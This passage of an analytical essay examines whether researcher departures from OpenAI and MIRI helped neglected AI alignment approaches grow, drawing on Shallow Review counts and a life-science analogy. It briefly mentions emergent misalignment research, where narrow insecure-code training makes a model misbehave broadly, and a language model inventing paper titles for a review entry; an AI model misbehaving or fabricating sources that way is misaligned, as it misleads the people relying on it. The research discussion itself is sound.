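A bigger problem is that the 2024 edition came out that December, after most of that year's departures, so the table has no baseline from before them. The first edition came out earlier, but it is hard to compare with later ones because the categories have changed every year and approaches change their names. That first edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, complained that the field had no common knowledge of "what is abandoned and why, what is renamed". One example is debate, in which AI systems argue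 against each other to help a human judge. The companion piece, *Appendices to the live agendas*, put debate in a "graveyard" with a note that it now went by other names. Two years later, Arb Research listed six new papers and posts on debate under its old name.

Of the approaches in the table, weak-to-strong generalisation is the most closely connected to a departure. It was the best-known work of OpenAI's Superalignment team, and it seems to have shrunk. The 2024 edition lists eight people working on it, including Leike. The 2025 edition lists three, of whom only Nora Belrose was also on the 2024 list. The other two, Joshua Engels and David Baek, appeared in the 2024 edition under interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

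This looks a little like the life-science pattern, in which people from a neighbouring subject moved in after the star had gone. But the comparison rests on two people, and the lists give only "some names". In the life sciences, newcomers also made up for the collaborators' lost papers, which doesn't seem to have happened here. Part of the shrinkage may come from how the papers were sorted, since at least one other paper with "weak to strong" in its title appears under a different heading.

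Agent foundations also shrank, according to the counts in the *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. MIRI accounted for 10 of the 18 people at organisations in this category. Without MIRI, eight remain, at Dovetail Research, CORAL and Orthogonal. The true loss is smaller, because the table counts only people at organisations, and some former members of MIRI's team, such as Demski, carried on independently. Still, nothing in these figures suggests an influx of outsiders.

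Funding is even harder to track. The 2024 edition lists publicly announced funding for 2023 and 2024, such as more than $10 million for guaranteed-safe AI, $1.7 million for ARC's theory work and $123,000 for the learning-theoretic agenda. The 2025 edition includes only a few amounts, which were not collected systematically and are not enough to show a trend.

### Approaches that companies had neglected

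In September 2024, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* identified three subjects on which AI companies had published little or nothing and had little incentive to start: model organisms (models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them), multi-agent safety and safety by design. Because the list was made before anyone could know which subjects would grow, tracking these three is a fairer test than picking out successes afterwards.

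Research on model organisms grew without anyone having to leave first. Early in 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model on one narrow bad habit, writing insecure code, could make it misbehave in many unrelated ways. Arb Research lists 17 papers and posts on this "emergent misalignment" within the year, 10 to 50 staff and more than $1 million in funding. OpenAI's own researchers wrote one of the papers, so companies turned out to have more incentive to do this work than *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* expected. The topic drew people in because the result was surprising and others could repeat it cheaply.

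The 2025 review gave multi-agent safety its own section, with six entries and 40 to 65 staff in total. This may mostly reflect a change in categories rather than growth, since the three most similar entries from the year before had between 21 and 110 staff in total.

Safety by design gained Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. He is working on "Scientist AI", a system meant to understand the world without pursuing goals in it. In 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that had about ten people that year. Like many of the newcomers in the life sciences, Bengio came from a neighbouring subject. But he was already one of the most eminent people in AI, so it is very unlikely that Leike or Christiano had been keeping him out.

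If companies neglected these subjects because they saw little to gain from them, no star was blocking work on them, and a star's departure wouldn't change much.

### AE Studio's programme

AE Studio, a software company, specialises in neglected approaches and funds the research largely from its consulting profits. The reasoning, which Berg (2023) set out in *The 'Neglected Approaches' Approach*, is that the leading research agendas may have reached local maxima, where small changes bring no improvement even though something much better exists elsewhere. It therefore makes sense to try many unlikely ideas and see which work.

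One neglected approach is self-other overlap. AE Studio trains a model so that its internal activity looks similar when it reasons about itself and when it reasons about others, while preserving its performance. AE Studio hopes that a model that distinguishes less between itself and others will be less likely to deceive people. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit, helped fund this work through its AI safety grants.

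AE Studio's programme for neglected approaches to alignment has expanded, from between 1 and 10 staff to about 15. But Berg published the plan for it on 18 December 2023, five months before Leike and Sutskever left OpenAI, and the reason he gave was that advanced AI seemed to be arriving sooner. The company had previously meant to spend its profits on brain-computer interfaces, which it hoped would make people better at solving problems such as alignment.

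The programme also has ties to the established field. According to *AE Studio*, a page on 80,000 Hours' careers site, the company has worked with Anthropic and with Redwood Research, a leading AI safety non-profit. The programme is still small enough to be easy to overlook. A commenter speaking for AE Studio pointed out that its entry in the 2025 review originally credited it with three papers whose titles did not exist, apparently invented by a language model, and the entry now has the right titles.

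AE Studio has also surveyed alignment researchers, and reports on its website that fewer than one in ten thought current methods would solve the core problem before artificial general intelligence arrives. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, the company takes this pessimism as support for neglected approaches, a conclusion it has an obvious interest in. A researcher with the same doubts might instead prefer to put more people on the leading approaches, or to slow AI down. A single survey also can't show whether opinions changed after anyone left.

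### Other reasons for growth

The field roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, from about 300 technical researchers to 600. With twice as many people, some will work on unusual subjects simply because the popular ones are crowded. The true growth may have been faster, since the *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* assumes that every organisation has always been its current size, and so counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it was founded.

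New funders are another explanation for grants that might otherwise be credited to the departures. In the 2024 edition, the learning-theoretic agenda's funders included ARIA, a British government research agency. A year later they also included UK AISI and Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy. The agenda's estimated staff stayed at three, so funding may grow well before staff does.

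More capable models have also created subjects that barely existed before, such as monitoring models' written reasoning. The 2025 review listed 17 papers and posts on this subject and put its staff at 10 to 100.

Leaders can also change direction without leaving. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, had been one of the main groups working on sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that split a model's internal activity into thousands of components, only a few of which are active at once, in the hope that each will match a recognisable concept. In March 2025 the team reported disappointing results on practical tasks and made this work a lower priority. Late that year it argued for what it called pragmatic interpretability, which Shallow Review's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) describes as using simple tools on concrete safety problems instead of trying to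 reverse-engineer the whole model.

Nanda's retreat from sparse autoencoders could lead newcomers to take the subject in new directions, as a leader's death can, or it could act as a recommendation and lead people to follow Nanda in leaving it. The 2025 review lists 44 papers and posts on sparse coding, more than on almost anything else, and a larger staff than the year before. But much of that work must have begun before the team changed its mind, so it is too early to tell which effect the retreat will have.

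The figures for the new direction don't help here. The website for the 2025 Shallow Review gives "pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability" the same staff estimate, 30 to 60, and what looks like the same list of names, including the philosopher David Chalmers, so somebody probably copied one entry into the other.

Nanda's change of mind bears on Planck's principle, since a prominent researcher gave up a favoured method because of the evidence. It also shows that counting departures would miss some of the field's most important changes. His retreat from sparse autoencoders could easily influence young researchers' choices more than most resignations do, because he is still there to recommend something else.

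### The life-science conditions, one by one

Azoulay and colleagues suspected that insiders would keep their advantage where research needs expensive shared equipment. In alignment, that equipment is computing power and access to the most capable models, and a few companies control both. When someone leaves, the company decides what to do with the computing power they used. By Arb Research's estimates, safety teams make up less than 5 percent of staff at each of the five large developers it compared, so that computing power may not stay with safety research.

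Much alignment work needs neither large amounts of computing power nor special access to a company's models. Theorists need very little computing power, and Betley and colleagues ran some of their experiments on a model anyone can download and others through OpenAI's ordinary paid service. Any openings that departures have created should be easiest to find in this kind of work.

Whether alignment is close-knit depends on the measure. Its leading figures coauthor papers and move between the same few employers. In the life sciences, such ties were associated with less entry by outsiders, though the evidence was weak. But the ideas in alignment are scattered, and a commenter on *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* thought the field had plenty of different viewpoints and too little convergence between them. The life-science link between coherence and entry was clearest when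 coherence was measured by how close the research topics were, and on that measure alignment looks fairly open.

Funding is more concentrated than ideas in alignment research. Coefficient Giving is listed as a funder of at least 15 of the approaches in the 2025 review, and it also paid for the review. A single funder with firm opinions could shape the field more than any individual star, and it remains when researchers leave. Its influence would resemble the indirect control that surviving collaborators may have had over NIH money.

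Informal forums make alignment research much easier to enter than biomedicine. Anyone can post a research idea on LessWrong, a discussion site where many alignment researchers publish, without a laboratory, a grant or a referee's approval. Before publishing AE Studio's plan there, Berg received comments from several established researchers, including Steve Byrnes and Joar Skalse. This openness helps newcomers, but it also makes departures less likely to have a large effect, because few people would have needed a star to leave before they could enter the field.

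Researchers can post an idea without being paid to work on it. *Survey of AI safety* describes most fellowships in the field as internship programmes for the AI companies, which suggests that many newcomers go where established employers want them.

The last condition is whether the person who left still has influence, and here alignment differs most from the life sciences. Leike leads a team at Anthropic, Christiano is back at ARC, and Nanda never left. They can still review work, advise funders and hire, so if eminence deters newcomers, most of that effect remains.

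### The case for an opening and the case against

One could argue that the departures created an opening for neglected approaches. A few well-known people and the lines of research they had started used to dominate the field, but Arb Research noticed that its own list had become "less charisma-based" by 2025. Since the departures, interpretability researchers have taken up weak-to-strong generalisation, ARC has adopted a new goal, and several subjects that companies neglected have attracted more people or money. In the life sciences, outsiders took about five years to make up for the lost papers. The 2025 review covers work only up to that November, about eighteen months after the Superalignment team broke up, so a real effect could still be mostly invisible.

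AE Studio's programme, Kosoy's agenda and the work on natural abstractions all began before the 2024 departures, which counts against much of the idea that neglected approaches gained from them. Research on emergent misalignment grew because of a striking discovery, and research on reasoning monitors grew because of new models. The two lines of research that lost their leading organisation or team, agent foundations and weak-to-strong generalisation, appear to have shrunk while the field around them grew by about a fifth a year. In the life sciences, by contrast, the death of a leading scientist left a subfield roughly the same size but with different people in it. The closest parallel here is Rosenblatt's death, which removed the main champion of a line of research that few others were ready to take up.

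The case against is stronger, mainly because it explains which approaches grew and which shrank. It doesn't rule out a modest effect, though. A departure that brought two or three people into a line of research with ten would matter a good deal to that line, but estimates such as "1–10" are too coarse to show it.
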